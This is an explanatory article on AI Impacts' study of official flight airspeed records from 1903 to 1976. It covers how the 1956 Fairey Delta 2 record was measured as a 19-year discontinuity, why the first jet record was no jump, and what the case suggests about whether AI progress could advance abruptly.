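# Flight airspeed records and jet propulsion: a test for discontinuous progress

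## What was the study testing, and what counts as an air speed record?

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020) identifies one jump well ahead of the earlier trend in official air speed records from 1903 to 1976. The jump came in 1956 with the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, and was worth 19 years of progress. The report doesn't discuss the arrival of jet engines, but its count of a single jump implies that there was none in 1945, when a jet first took the record.

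### Why a group studying AI looked at aircraft

AI Impacts is a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. According to Discover, its founders came from the University of California, Berkeley, and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. AI Impacts published its airspeed page on 7 February 2020. The page is one of 21 case studies in the group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal, Daniel Kokotajlo and others, which also covers pyramids, bridges, superconductors and chess programs.

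AI Impacts wanted to know whether AI might make a sudden jump on its way to human-level ability. If AI improves steadily, people can use past trends to see roughly what is coming, and governments and rival developers have time to react. A jump would give them much less warning and could put whoever made it far ahead of everyone else. AI Impacts argues that advanced AI arriving this way would be more likely to shift power on a large scale, and more likely to be disruptive and dangerous. The answer also affects which research is worth doing now. Extending current trends to predict when human-level AI will arrive makes sense if progress will stay steady, but work on preparation and warning signs looks more useful if a jump is likely.

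The group's wiki lists the airspeed page under "takeoff speed". AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far greater ability, and people who study it disagree about how fast it would be. A fast takeoff could come from a jump in ability or from steep but steady growth.

AI Impacts uses aircraft and other older technologies as a reference class for AI, meaning a set of past cases used to estimate how likely something is in a new case. If few of these technologies ever leapt decades ahead of trend, a prediction that AI will do so needs a specific reason, but it needs less support if such leaps were common. AI Impacts treats the frequency of leaps as a starting point, to be adjusted with evidence about AI. It also wanted to see whether past jumps happened in the circumstances people cite when they predict one for AI (for instance, whether progress in conceptual work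 is more prone to jumps).

The study's weak spot is how it selected cases. AI Impacts was looking for jumps. It offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples, as Discover reported, gathered around ninety suggestions, and pursued those that looked promising and had usable data. AI Impacts says in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* that it wasn't trying to measure how often jumps occur within a well-specified reference class. Its counts give at best a loose upper bound on how often they occur in similar technologies. Airspeed was presumably selected the same way, so the fact that its history contains a jump is weak evidence of anything. The jump's size and timing are more informative.

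### What AI Impacts means by a jump

AI Impacts uses "discontinuity" to mean a new record well ahead of what the earlier trend predicted. It measures a discontinuity in years, by taking the number of years the advance would have taken at the past rate and subtracting the number that actually passed since the last record. Using years makes it possible to compare aeroplanes with bridges. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large, and doesn't report anything smaller than 10. The Fairey Delta 2's record was a discontinuity of 19 years, towards the small end of moderate.

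A large discontinuity can be misleading if the earlier records are few or widely scattered, because any trend line through them is then a guess. For example, two improvements to cotton gins, in 1747 and 1788, each appear more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but AI Impacts thinks both could easily reflect ignorance of what earlier machines could do. So a researcher also judged by eye whether each discontinuity was a clear departure from a well-established trend, and AI Impacts calls those that passed "robust".

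A jump also differs from a change in growth rate, which is a lasting change in how fast records rise. For example, a hypothetical machine's record output might start at 100 units and rise by 2 a year, reaching 120 after ten years. The table shows three ways it might continue.

| Year | Old trend goes on | One jump, then the old pace | Faster growth from year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
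| 15 | 130 | 170 | 145 |
| 20 | 140 | 180 | 170 |
| 25 | 150 | 190 | 195 |
| 30 | 160 | 200 | 220 |

With the jump, the machine reaches 170 in year 15. The old trend would have reached 170 in year 35, so this is a discontinuity of 20 years. Progress then returns to 2 units a year. With faster growth, the first new record arrives only seven and a half years early, and neither it nor any later step reaches the ten-year threshold for AI Impacts to report it. Yet the machine with faster growth is ahead by year 25, so counting only discontinuities would miss the bigger change.

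In the real records, AI Impacts found both a jump and faster growth. Speeds rose by an average of 16 mph a year up to the last record before the Fairey Delta 2, and by 129 mph a year from around that time until 1965. The two findings overlap somewhat, because the 129 mph figure matches a calculation that starts from the 1955 record and so includes the jump itself. Starting from the Fairey Delta 2's own speed gives about 103 mph a year, which is still more than six times the old pace.

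### What the record measures

Airspeed is how fast an aircraft moves through the surrounding air, while ground speed is how fast it moves over the earth. An aircraft flying at 600 mph through the air with a 30 mph tailwind has a ground speed of 630 mph. Airspeed is the better measure of the aircraft because lift and drag depend on it, but it is hard for an outsider to check, and air speed records are based on timing over the ground. The rules in FAI (2024) define a course by distance along the earth's surface, and speed as that distance divided by the time taken.

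Flying the course in both directions cancels out the effect of the wind. Our pilot goes out at 630 mph and comes back at 570, so the average is 600 again. Rhodes (2011) recounts in *Absolute Blackbirds* how Eldon Joersz and George Morgan did this in an American SR-71 Blackbird in July 1976. They crossed an electronic timing gate, flew 25 kilometres to a second gate, then turned round and repeated the run from the other end. One engine cut out on the way back. They kept the nose down because the rules allowed the aircraft's altitude to vary by no more than 150 feet. The average of the two runs became the record.

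The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), which representatives of eight countries founded in Paris in October 1905, ratifies such flights. FAI (2026) describes itself as the sole international authority over aeronautical records. It ratifies a speed, or accepts it as official, based on evidence that must include an approved observer who was present at the attempt, according to Air & Space's *Who holds the altitude record for an airplane?* An official record is therefore the fastest speed anyone has flown under supervision, and the aircraft may be able to fly faster. Rhodes notes that several pilots flew the SR-71 faster than its official record outside sanctioned attempts.

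The FAI keeps separate records for many categories of aircraft, by weight and engine among other things. It also keeps a few "absolute" records, which Marcel Meyer, then its executive director, described to Air & Space as the best performances from all classes of aeroplane, whatever their weight or means of propulsion. AI Impacts used a similar series. It took only the official records from Wikipedia's list of airspeed records, which it had not verified. It understood the list to cover the fastest crewed aircraft of any class that can take off under their own power, but said the list doesn't explain this well.

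To count as a record holder, an aircraft must take off under its own power. The X-15, an American rocket plane, reached 4,519 mph in 1967, about twice the SR-71's record, but it was released in midair from a B-52 bomber. Air & Space explains that, for altitude records, this puts the X-15 in a separate category from aircraft that take off from the ground. The speed series also leaves it out, and Guinness World Records' *Fastest speed for a manned aircraft* makes the same distinction.

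AI Impacts says that it used only official records, but its data begin in 1903, two years before the FAI existed. The 1903 entry, 6.82 mph, is the ground speed of the Wright brothers' first flight, made into a gusty headwind. The Wrights put their airspeed at about 31 mph. Using the airspeed instead makes little difference, lowering the average increase up to 1955 by about half a mile per hour per year.

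### Propellers, jets and rockets

All three kinds of engine in this history push an aircraft forward by throwing something backward. The thrust depends on how much mass the engine throws each second and how much speed it adds. An engine can produce 5,000 newtons of thrust by taking in 100 kilograms of air a second and adding 50 metres per second to its speed, or by taking in 10 kilograms a second and adding 500 metres per second.

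A piston engine with a propeller works the first way. Fuel burns in closed cylinders and drives pistons, which turn a shaft connected to the propeller. The propeller blades act as small rotating wings, pushing a large mass of air backward fairly gently. This is efficient at low speed. But the blade tips move faster than the aircraft, and as they get near the speed of sound, the propeller wastes more and more of the engine's power.

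A turbojet has no propeller. Air enters at the front, a compressor squeezes it, and fuel burns in it continuously. The hot gas expands through a turbine, a set of blades that takes just enough energy from the flow to turn the compressor, and then leaves through a nozzle at the back. A turbojet moves less air than a propeller does, but expels it much faster. This suits fast flight because an air-breathing engine can only push an aircraft forward if its exhaust leaves faster than the aircraft is travelling. Many fast jets also have an afterburner, which burns more fuel in the exhaust behind the turbine. The Fairey Delta 2 had one behind its Rolls-Royce Avon engine, according to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*.

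A rocket carries its own oxygen, or a chemical that supplies it, instead of taking in air. It can therefore work at any altitude, even in space, but it uses up its propellant within minutes.

### The course of the record

Six records give the outline of the series.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston and propeller | 26 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston and propeller | 469 |
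| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 606 |
| 1955 | F-100C Super Sabre | Turbojet | 822 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet | 1,132 |
| 1976 | SR-71 Blackbird | Turbojet | 2,193 |

The Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first official speed record in France, at a speed a cyclist could match. Propeller aircraft added about 440 mph over the next 33 years. The switch from propellers to jets between 1939 and 1945 added another 137 mph, and jets added 216 mph over the following decade. The record then rose by 310 mph in less than seven months, when one turbojet aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, took it from another, the Super Sabre fighter. The Fairey Delta 2 was a single-seat research aircraft with a triangular wing. According to the RAF Museum, the British government commissioned it because the country had fallen far behind in supersonic design. After 1956 the record nearly doubled again,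 with most of that gain made by 1965.

Nobody appears to have beaten the 1976 record as of late 2026. FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, the archive entry for the record, gives its status as "retired by changes of the sporting code", which points to a change of categories rather than a faster flight. Joersz's record was for a straight course of "15/25 km", and the 2024 rules list straight courses of 3 and 15 kilometres only. The FAI wrote in *40 Years Ago Today* (2016) that the record still stood, as did New Atlas in *SR-71 successor?*, a 2026 article about a prototype from the American company Hermeus that broke the sound barrier that March. The prototype has no crew, so it couldn't take this record at any speed. NASA has quietly begun a project to return an SR-71 to the air, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Asked Several Former SR-71A Staffers To Help Secret Restart* (2026).

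## How was the 1956 jump measured, and how firm is the figure?

AI Impacts' measure of a discontinuity can be written as a formula:

discontinuity in years = (new record − last record) ÷ past rate − years since the last record

The past rate is the average yearly progress from a chosen starting record to the last record before the one being tested. Calculating it requires at least two earlier records, since fewer would give no trend to compare the new record with.

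Subtracting the years since the last record leaves only the progress beyond the old trend, so catching up after a pause doesn't count. If a record stood for a hundred years and someone then beat it by exactly a hundred years' worth of progress, the discontinuity would be zero.

### The calculation for the Fairey Delta 2

AI Impacts started from the Wright brothers' 6.82 mph in December 1903. The last record before the Fairey Delta 2 was the Super Sabre's 822.1 mph in August 1955. In decimal years, the past rate was:

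(822.1 − 6.82) ÷ (1955.64 − 1903.96) = 15.8 mph a year

The Fairey Delta 2 reached 1,132 mph on 10 March 1956, a gain of 309.9 mph in a little over half a year:

309.9 ÷ 15.8 − 0.55 = 19 years

The two key speeds are reliable, even though AI Impacts took them from a Wikipedia list it hadn't verified. FAI's *Peter Twiss (GBR)* lists the Fairey Delta 2's speed as 1,822 km/h (1,132 mph), and FAI's *H.A. Hanes (USA)* lists the Super Sabre's as 1,323.312 km/h (822.3 mph). According to Guinness World Records' *1956*, Twiss made runs of 1,117 and 1,147 mph at 38,000 feet, and the official speed is their average. The jump would still be 18 years using the slower run alone, and 20 using the faster one.

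Speed Record Club's *Officially Recognised Speed Records* gives the same speeds for 1955 and 1956 but differs from the Wikipedia list in places. For instance, it leaves out two British seaplane records from 1929 and lists a German record from March 1939 at 464 mph instead of 467. These differences don't affect the 19-year figure, because the past rate depends only on the first and last records of the trend, and the differences fall between them.

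The size of a jump also depends on how often people set records. If another aircraft had flown 977 mph, halfway between the Super Sabre and the Fairey Delta 2, at the start of December 1955, that record would have been about 9.5 years ahead of trend and the Fairey Delta 2's about 8 years ahead. Both are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, so it would probably have reported no jump, even though the fastest official speed in March 1956 would have been the same.

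### Where the trend starts

AI Impacts treated everything from 1903 to 1955 as one trend, including the Wright brothers' unofficial ground speed. The Speed Record Club's list begins in 1906 with Santos-Dumont.

The table shows how the size of the jump changes with the starting record. It also shows the jump if the earlier trend was exponential, with speed growing by a constant percentage each year instead of a constant number of miles per hour. AI Impacts published only the 19-year figure in the first row. The other figures are new calculations from the same list of records.

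| Trend starts from | Average gain (mph a year) | Jump if linear (years) | Jump if exponential (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903, Wright Flyer | 15.8 | 19.1 | 2.9 |
| 1906, Santos-Dumont 14-bis | 16.3 | 18.4 | 3.9 |
| 1920, first record after the First World War | 18.3 | 16.4 | 6.7 |
| 1945, Gloster Meteor | 22.0 | 13.5 | 9.7 |
| 1952, F-86D Sabre | 44.9 | 6.3 | 4.8 |

Leaving out the Wright brothers' flight reduces the 1956 jump by less than a year. Starting from the first jet record in 1945 reduces it more, because speeds rose faster after the war than before it, but the jump is still more than ten years.

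A linear estimate falls below ten years only if the past rate was more than about 29 mph a year, nearly double AI Impacts' figure. Measuring from November 1952 gives such a rate, but that start date favors a high figure, because the previous record had stood for four years and seven records then followed in less than three. Starting one record earlier, in September 1948, includes the four years without a record and puts the jump at nearly 14 years.

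A least-squares fit to the official records from 1906 to 1955 also gives a jump of 19 years. The fit finds the straight line that comes closest to all the points, and that line rises by about 15.6 mph a year. AI Impacts calculated the rate from only the first and last records, so one unusual record at either end could have distorted it.

### A straight line or a curve

The size of the jump depends most on whether the trend is assumed to be linear or exponential. On an exponential trend from 1903, speeds grew by about 9.7% a year. At that rate, the Fairey Delta 2's 38% gain over the Super Sabre equals about three and a half years of growth. Half a year had passed between the two records, so the jump shrinks to three years, and AI Impacts wouldn't have reported it.

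AI Impacts generally expects a trend to be either linear or exponential and doesn't search for better-fitting curves. It leans towards exponential in ambiguous cases, but tends to treat a trend as linear if it doesn't curve upward. For airspeed, it used the figure based on a linear trend.

The records support that choice. An exponential curve drawn from the Wright brothers' flight to the Super Sabre's gives 181 mph for April 1939, when the actual record was 469 mph. A straight line between the same two points gives 565 mph, an error about a third as large. The least-squares line fits far better than either. Every official record from 1906 to 1953 lies within 40 mph of it, including those set by biplanes, seaplanes and early jets. The Super Sabre's record was about 63 mph above the line, and the Fairey Delta 2's was about 365 mph above it.

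AI Impacts allowed for some doubt by giving the exponential trend a weight of 0.1 and the linear trend 0.9. An ordinary weighted average of the two results gives a jump of 17.47 years, while a weighted geometric average, which multiplies the results instead of adding them, gives 15.81 years. The jump falls below ten years only if the exponential trend gets more than 56% of the weight in the ordinary average, or more than about 34% in the geometric one.

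For the jet years alone, it is much harder to choose between a straight line and an exponential curve. Speeds rose by only about a third between 1945 and 1955, and over so small a rise the two are never more than about 8 mph apart. But the straight line gives a jump of 13.5 years, while the exponential gives 9.7, which is just too small to report. Someone who thinks that only jets are relevant, and that technologies usually improve by percentages, could reasonably say that the Fairey Delta 2 falls just short. The 19-year figure is fair for the whole series, but it is at the top of the plausible range.

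### The judgement that the jump is robust

In a post summarizing the whole investigation, Grace (2020) explains that she used her own judgment to decide which discontinuities were robust. Of the 63 events that produced a discontinuity of any size, she counted only 15 as robust. The Fairey Delta 2 is one of five in that group that produced a moderate discontinuity.

Grace says that much of the data seemed at least somewhat unreliable to her and that the methods involved many judgements. She wouldn't be surprised if more work changed the list of robust events by one or two, but she would be if the list gained or lost more than three. AI Impacts also expects many minor errors to remain in the collection, based on how many it had already found and corrected.

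Airspeed looks like one of the safer entries. The roughly 60 earlier records lie close to a straight line, and the Fairey Delta 2 is far above it. Before 1956, the largest gain from one official record to the next was the Meteor's 137 mph, which followed six years of war without official records. The Fairey Delta 2 added more than twice that in seven months. Only a large error in the 1955 or 1956 speed could erase the jump, and the FAI's entries rule that out. It is still uncertain how many years of progress at the earlier rate the jump equals.

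### Why 1965 doesn't count as a second jump

AI Impacts reconsiders the trend at each new record. When progress seems to have sped up, AI Impacts generally starts a new trend at the third point. It assumes fast progress will continue after two jumps in a row, but not after one.

Because of this rule, airspeed has one discontinuity instead of two. In May 1965 the Lockheed YF-12A, an American prototype interceptor, raised the record from 1,666 to 2,070 mph. FAI's *R.L. Stephens (USA)* confirms the new speed, at 3,331.507 km/h. If the trend were still measured from 1903, the past rate by then would have been 28 mph a year, and the 404 mph gain would have been a jump of about 11 years.

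AI Impacts instead treated the faster period as a new trend. Speeds rose by about 123 mph a year from the Super Sabre's record up to 1962. At that rate, the YF-12A's gain was worth 3.3 years of progress, and 2.8 years had passed, so the jump was about half a year. Starting the new trend from the Fairey Delta 2 makes the jump about two years. The choice between these starting records makes little difference, provided the faster period is treated as a new trend.

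AI Impacts had to judge whether to start a new trend. The series doesn't contain two reportable jumps in a row. Measured against the long trend, the record after the Fairey Delta 2, set by an American F-101A Voodoo in December 1957, was less than two years early, and the F-104A Starfighter's record the following May was about eight years early. AI Impacts seems to have gone by the overall shape of the series. That was sensible, because a forecaster in 1965 who still expected 28 mph a year would have been ignoring nine years of rapid gains.

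Splitting a series can also create jumps. AI Impacts (2019) found no discontinuities in land speed records when it treated them as one linear trend, but it found four, of 12 to 25 years, when it divided them into several trends. Land speeds had been rising by 1.8 mph a year before jet-propelled cars took over, so a trend fitted only to those slow years makes the later gains look very large. In airspeed, the new trend covers fast years, so the next large gain looks ordinary.

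### How much faster progress became

Excluding the 1956 jump, the record rose by about 103 mph a year in the period that AI Impacts identified as faster, which ran to 1965. The YF-12A contributed 404 of the 938 mph gained. If the period ends instead at the previous record, a Soviet one from July 1962, the rate is 84 mph a year, still more than five times the old pace. The finding that progress sped up is therefore much less sensitive to these choices than the 19-year figure is.

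In percentage terms, though, the record grew by about 6.8% a year between 1956 and 1965, roughly double the 3.2% of the decade after the first jet record but below the 9.7% average from 1903 to 1955. That earlier average was high because early aircraft were so slow that small gains were large in proportion. Someone who thinks of speed as growing exponentially would see the years after 1956 as a recovery from a slow decade rather than a new era.

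The faster period also ended abruptly. From 1965 to 1976 the record rose by only 123 mph, or about 11 mph a year, which was slower than the average before the Fairey Delta 2. If the record had kept rising by 103 mph a year after 1965, it would have reached about 3,200 mph by July 1976, when the SR-71 set it at 2,193 mph.

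## Why did the first jet record not break the trend, when a 1956 jet did?

The Gloster Meteor was the first jet to hold the official record. H. J. Wilson flew one at 606.4 mph off Herne Bay on 7 November 1945, beating the Messerschmitt Me 209's record of April 1939 by 137 mph. But propeller aircraft had been gaining about 13 mph a year, so over those six and a half years the trend accounts for more than half of the gain. The Meteor was also close to the speed of sound, where drag rises so steeply that extra thrust adds little speed. Going much faster required a differently shaped aircraft, such as the Fairey Delta 2.

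### The Meteor's four years

Measured from the Wright brothers' flight, as AI Impacts did for the Delta 2, the past rate in 1939 was:

(469.2 − 6.8) ÷ (1939.32 − 1903.96) = 13.1 mph a year

The Meteor's discontinuity was therefore:

137.2 ÷ 13.1 − 6.5 = 4 years

AI Impacts published no figure for the Meteor. Its jump size here, like the others below, is a new calculation from the same list of records. Speeds had grown by 12.7% a year up to 1939. On an exponential trend at that rate, the Meteor's 29% gain was only about two years of progress, and it arrived more than four years late.

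The wartime delay is only part of the explanation. The Meteor's gain equaled 10.5 years of progress at the earlier trend, so it would have passed the ten-year threshold only if someone had flown that fast within six months of the Me 209's record, by late October 1939. To pass the threshold in November 1945, the Meteor would have needed to fly at about 685 mph, a speed no official record reached until 1952.

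### What the wartime gap hides

Aircraft improved quickly during the war, though nobody set official records. In October 1941 the German pilot Heini Dittmar secretly flew a rocket-powered Messerschmitt Me 163A at 624 mph, over the same distance as the FAI's three-kilometre course. If that flight had counted, it would have been a jump of about 9.4 years, and another 8 mph would have taken it over the threshold. On an exponential trend, it would have been almost exactly on time.

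Counting Dittmar's 1941 rocket flight would also have removed the Meteor from the list, since the Meteor was slower. Official records didn't clearly pass Dittmar's 624 mph until nearly six years later, in August 1947, when an American research jet, the Douglas Skystreak, reached 641 mph. So the official list shows one moderate step in 1945, whereas the fastest aircraft made a bigger step in 1941. AI Impacts would not have reported either step as a jump, although the 1941 step comes very close to qualifying.

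### Why propellers stopped gaining

Jets may have made a large difference even though the jump in 1945 was modest, because propeller aircraft probably couldn't have kept up the old pace. Motor Sport's *The Air Speed Record* describes two attempts to beat the Me 209 with propeller aircraft. Fiat expected its CS15 to reach 525 mph, and the designers of Britain's Heston racer estimated 480, but neither aircraft took the record. In 2017 a heavily modified Mustang fighter set a piston-engine record of 531 mph, only 62 mph faster than the Me 209 had flown 78 years earlier.

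Piston-engine aircraft were hard to make faster partly because a piston engine supplies a roughly fixed amount of power, and power is thrust multiplied by speed. If 1,600 horsepower reaches the air, it gives 2,000 pounds of thrust at 300 mph but only 1,000 pounds at 600 mph. Drag grows with the square of speed, so doubling an aircraft's speed quadruples the drag and takes about eight times the power.

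The propeller also loses efficiency. A blade tip moves forward with the aircraft while it spins, and the two motions are at right angles. When the aircraft flies at 469 mph, a tip spinning at 600 mph moves through the air at about 760 mph, which is roughly the speed of sound near the ground. Shock waves then form on the blade, increasing its drag and reducing its thrust.

A turbojet avoids both problems, since it has no propeller and its thrust falls much less as the aircraft speeds up. The Lockheed P-80R, which took the record in June 1947, had an engine with 4,600 pounds of take-off thrust, according to Time's *Science*. If the engine kept all that thrust at 624 mph, it delivered the equivalent of about 7,700 horsepower, compared with 3,100 from the piston engine behind Italy's 1934 seaplane record.

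### Why early jets gained slowly

Engineers describe high speeds by Mach number, an aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it. Sound travels more slowly in the colder air at high altitude. Mach 1 is about 760 mph near sea level but about 660 mph at 36,000 feet, according to Air & Space's *When Slower Was Faster*.

Drag starts to climb well before Mach 1 because air speeds up as it passes over a wing. The Air Force Test Center's *Meeting the Challenge of Supersonic Flight* explains that the flow over the wings can be supersonic when the aircraft is flying at only seven-tenths of the speed of sound. Shock waves form where the flow slows down again. These waves take energy from the flow, which adds drag. They also move back and forth, disturbing the airflow and upsetting the aircraft's balance.

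The P-80R beat the previous record by only 8 mph. It used half its thrust to gain its last 70 mph, but would have needed only about a fifth if drag had kept rising with the square of speed. Its designer, Clarence Johnson, told Time that beyond this point "the drag curve is almost vertical."

The table shows how slowly the record approached Mach 1 and how far it exceeded it in 1955 and 1956. The Mach numbers for the Meteor and the Delta 2 are estimates. The others come from Time, FlightGlobal's *700 m.p.h* and two pages on This Day in Aviation, *31 October 1959* and *20 August 1955*.

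| Date | Aircraft | Speed (mph) | Mach number | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1945 | Gloster Meteor | 606 | 0.80 | Near the ground |
| June 1947 | P-80R | 624 | 0.81 | Near the ground |
| November 1952 | F-86D Sabre | 699 | 0.90 | Near the ground |
| October 1953 | YF-100A Super Sabre | 755 | 0.99 | Near the ground |
| August 1955 | F-100C Super Sabre | 822 | 1.25 | 40,000 feet |
| March 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | 1,132 | 1.7 | 38,000 feet |

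By 1953, speed records depended heavily on air temperature as well as the aircraft. When William Barnes set a record in an F-86D that July, he flew 90 feet above the desert around California's Salton Sea, in air at 104°F. Time reported that the speed of sound there was 797 mph, compared with 764 mph at 60°F. The 33 mph difference was nearly twice the margin by which Barnes beat the previous record. The Spectator (1953) noted that the FAI's rules couldn't standardize temperature, so pilots were looking for hot places to fly.

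Three improvements eventually took jets past this region. The first was swept-back wings. The speed-up of air over a wing depends mainly on the part of the airflow perpendicular to the leading edge, so a wing swept back 45 degrees at Mach 0.9 behaves roughly like a straight wing at Mach 0.64. The second was thinner wings. At supersonic speeds, halving a wing's thickness relative to its front-to-back length cuts the drag from its shock waves to about a quarter. The third was the afterburner, which raised the thrust of the F-100C's engine from 9,700 to 14,800 pounds.

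The Meteor and the P-80R had straight wings and no afterburner. In 1948 the Sabre became the first record holder with swept wings, and by the early 1950s the F-86D had added an afterburner. The Super Sabre had an afterburner and more sharply swept wings, and was the first American fighter that could fly faster than sound in level flight.

### The Fairey Delta 2

The Delta 2 took this approach much further. Its triangular wing had a leading edge swept back 60 degrees and was only 4% as thick as it was long from front to back (Feik, 1974, *Analysis of Flight and Tunnel Tests on the Fairey Delta 2 Research Aircraft*). Even at Mach 1.7, the part of the airflow's speed perpendicular to that edge was only about Mach 0.86. The triangular shape also made such a thin wing strong enough to use.

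The Delta 2 flew 310 mph faster than the F-100C with what was probably a weaker engine, which suggests that most of the gain came from lower drag. Feik lists its engine as an Avon giving 11,820 pounds of thrust with the afterburner on, a fifth less than the F-100C had. Guinness World Records names a different version of the Avon for the record aircraft, so its exact thrust that day is uncertain. The Delta 2 was also a small research aircraft with a wingspan of about 26 feet, whereas the F-100C was a fighter with a span of nearly 39 feet and room for four cannon.

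Feik says that when Fairey designed the aircraft, engineers knew very little in detail about how any aircraft behaved at these speeds, least of all one with a delta wing and no tail. Peter Twiss first flew it in October 1954. The engine failed on the fourteenth flight, and Twiss crash-landed the aircraft instead of ejecting. Repairs took 11 months.

Twiss set the record by flying a nine-mile course between Chichester and Ford, on England's south coast, once in each direction. According to a newsreel held by Learning on Screen, RAF radar stations tracked the aircraft and guided him over cameras on the ground, more than seven miles below. Papers Past's *1132 Miles an Hour by British Plane* reproduces a press report in which Twiss said that it was "fairly routine stuff." He had made 16 flights at around that speed since January. The aircraft's ability had therefore grown over months of testing,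 but the official list recorded the whole increase on one day.

### The move to high altitude

The FAI also began accepting records set at much higher altitudes. In 1947 a record aircraft had to stay below 246 feet over the course and 1,312 feet in the turns beyond it. Time called these rules antiquated and dangerous for jets, and predicted that future attempts would take place at high altitude. The FAI had planned to revise its rules as early as the autumn of 1946, according to *Speed Realities* (1946), an article in an aircraft engineering journal. But Time reported in July 1953 that official records still had to be set close to the ground.

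The F-100C's flight of August 1955 was the first speed record at high altitude. This Day in Aviation explains that earlier pilots had flown low so that observers could measure their speed, and that rising speeds had made this too dangerous. It's unclear exactly when the FAI changed its rules. A longer course of 15 to 25 kilometres was in use by October 1953, but the YF-100A flew it within 100 feet of the ground. The rules in FAI (2024) still set a height limit of 500 metres above the ground for the three-kilometre course, but no such limit for the 15-kilometre course.

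Thin air makes supersonic flight much easier. At 38,000 feet, air is only about 27% as dense as at sea level. Leaving shock waves aside, the air pressed on the Delta 2 at 1,132 mph about as hard as it would have at 590 mph near the ground. A jet engine also loses thrust in thin air, but for a supersonic aircraft the lower drag matters more. An aircraft that can't pass Mach 1 is better off near the ground, where Mach 1 is about 100 mph faster. The old rule therefore did little harm to the early jets but would have held back the supersonic ones.

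The new altitude doesn't directly explain the 310 mph gain, though, because the F-100C and the Delta 2 both flew high, and the FAI's entries list them under the same type of course. The old rule didn't distort the past rate either, since that rate depends only on the first and last records. The F-100C's gain put it less than three years ahead of trend. If the F-100C hadn't set its record, the Delta 2 would have taken the title from the YF-100A, and its jump would have been almost 23 years.

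Another possibility is that the old rule had created a backlog of aircraft that could already fly at 1,000 mph but had not had a chance to set a record. Any such delay was short for the Delta 2, which by Twiss's account had been flying that fast only since January 1956, months after the F-100C had shown that the FAI would accept a high-altitude record.

There would probably have been no jump if the FAI had kept record attempts near the ground. In August 1961 a US Navy Phantom set a record of 903 mph on the low three-kilometre course. After the YF-100A's 755 mph in 1953, that would have been only about two years ahead of trend. The move to high altitude made a large gain possible, and the Delta 2's design explains why one aircraft achieved so much of that gain at once.

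### The rocket aircraft missing from the list

The Delta 2 was the first aircraft to set an official record above 1,000 mph, but other pilots had already flown faster. NASA's *50th Anniversary of First Mach 2 Flight Recalled* (2003) recounts that Scott Crossfield reached Mach 2, just over 1,290 mph, in the Douglas D-558-II Skyrocket in November 1953. A converted B-29 bomber released the Skyrocket at 32,000 feet. Crossfield climbed to 72,000 feet under rocket power and reached top speed in a shallow dive. Less than a month later, Chuck Yeager flew another rocket aircraft, the Bell X-1A, at about 1,612 mph.

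The midair launch disqualified these aircraft, as it later did the X-15. They also didn't fly level over a measured course. When the X-1A climbed to 90,000 feet in 1954, its release from a B-29 ruled out an official altitude record too, according to the August 30, 1954, issue of *Aviation Week*.

The Delta 2 would not have set a record on a list of all crewed aircraft, because it was 480 mph slower than the X-1A had been more than two years earlier. The jumps on such a list would come in the rocket years. Three weeks after Crossfield's record, Yeager flew about 320 mph faster, a jump of about 12 years on a straight line from 1903, although AI Impacts might have started a new trend by then.

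The rocket flights also make the 1956 jump less surprising than it looks from the official list alone. In June 1947, Time reported that most airmen expected the next major gain to come when a radically different aircraft broke the sound barrier. Johnson thought that would take about three years, but Yeager did it that October in the Bell X-1. Crossfield later told NASA that data from the Skyrocket helped design the next several generations of aircraft. Someone in 1955 who knew about this work had good reason to expect much faster jets, even though the trend in the official records was only 16 mph more each year.

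### Jet cars

Jet cars followed a similar pattern. Until 1963, every car that held the land speed record used its engine to turn its wheels. AI Impacts (2019) split the land speed record into several trends and found four jumps. All four came from jet-propelled vehicles, but none came from the first jet car to take the record.

The growth rate of the land speed record changed much more sharply than that of the airspeed record. From the second jet vehicle's record in 1964 through 1965, the land speed record rose by 164 mph a year, compared with 1.8 mph a year just before. Jet aircraft took more than a decade to produce a comparable change.

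The speed of sound probably explains much of the difference. A jet car doesn't depend on its tyres' grip to push it forward, and the first one to take the record, in 1963, reached only 407 mph. Jet cars could gain nearly 200 mph more before meeting the drag near the speed of sound that the Meteor had faced from the start. They had done so by November 1965, when the record reached 601 mph, almost the Meteor's speed. Progress then slowed on land as well, and the record didn't reach 633 mph until 1983.

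## What does the case say about how abruptly AI could advance?

The airspeed record is weak evidence about AI on its own. It is one of 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, and its single jump was modest. It matters mainly as part of an argument that technologies seldom leap far ahead of trend, so AI probably won't either. People who study AI disagree about whether that argument is sound.

### Airspeed among the 38 trends

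AI Impacts found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of the 38 trends, including airspeed. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a robust jump that was large (a century or more). Ten events produced all of these large jumps, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt. The Delta 2 is one of five events that produced moderate robust jumps, along with the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa.

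Because of how AI Impacts chose its trends, these rates are at best a loose upper bound for technology in general. Even so, the average trend had only about one large robust jump per thousand years, and such jumps accounted for about 14% of its progress.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had at first taken her group's trouble finding good cases as a sign that few existed, but the group later found many jumps where it wasn't looking for them.

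### How the metric can create a jump

Aircraft produced a much bigger jump on a different metric. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in a modified bomber that took about 16 hours. AI Impacts measured this as a 351-year jump in the speed at which a military payload could cross the ocean. Yet the bomber averaged 106 knots (122 mph), slower than the official airspeed record of 1913.

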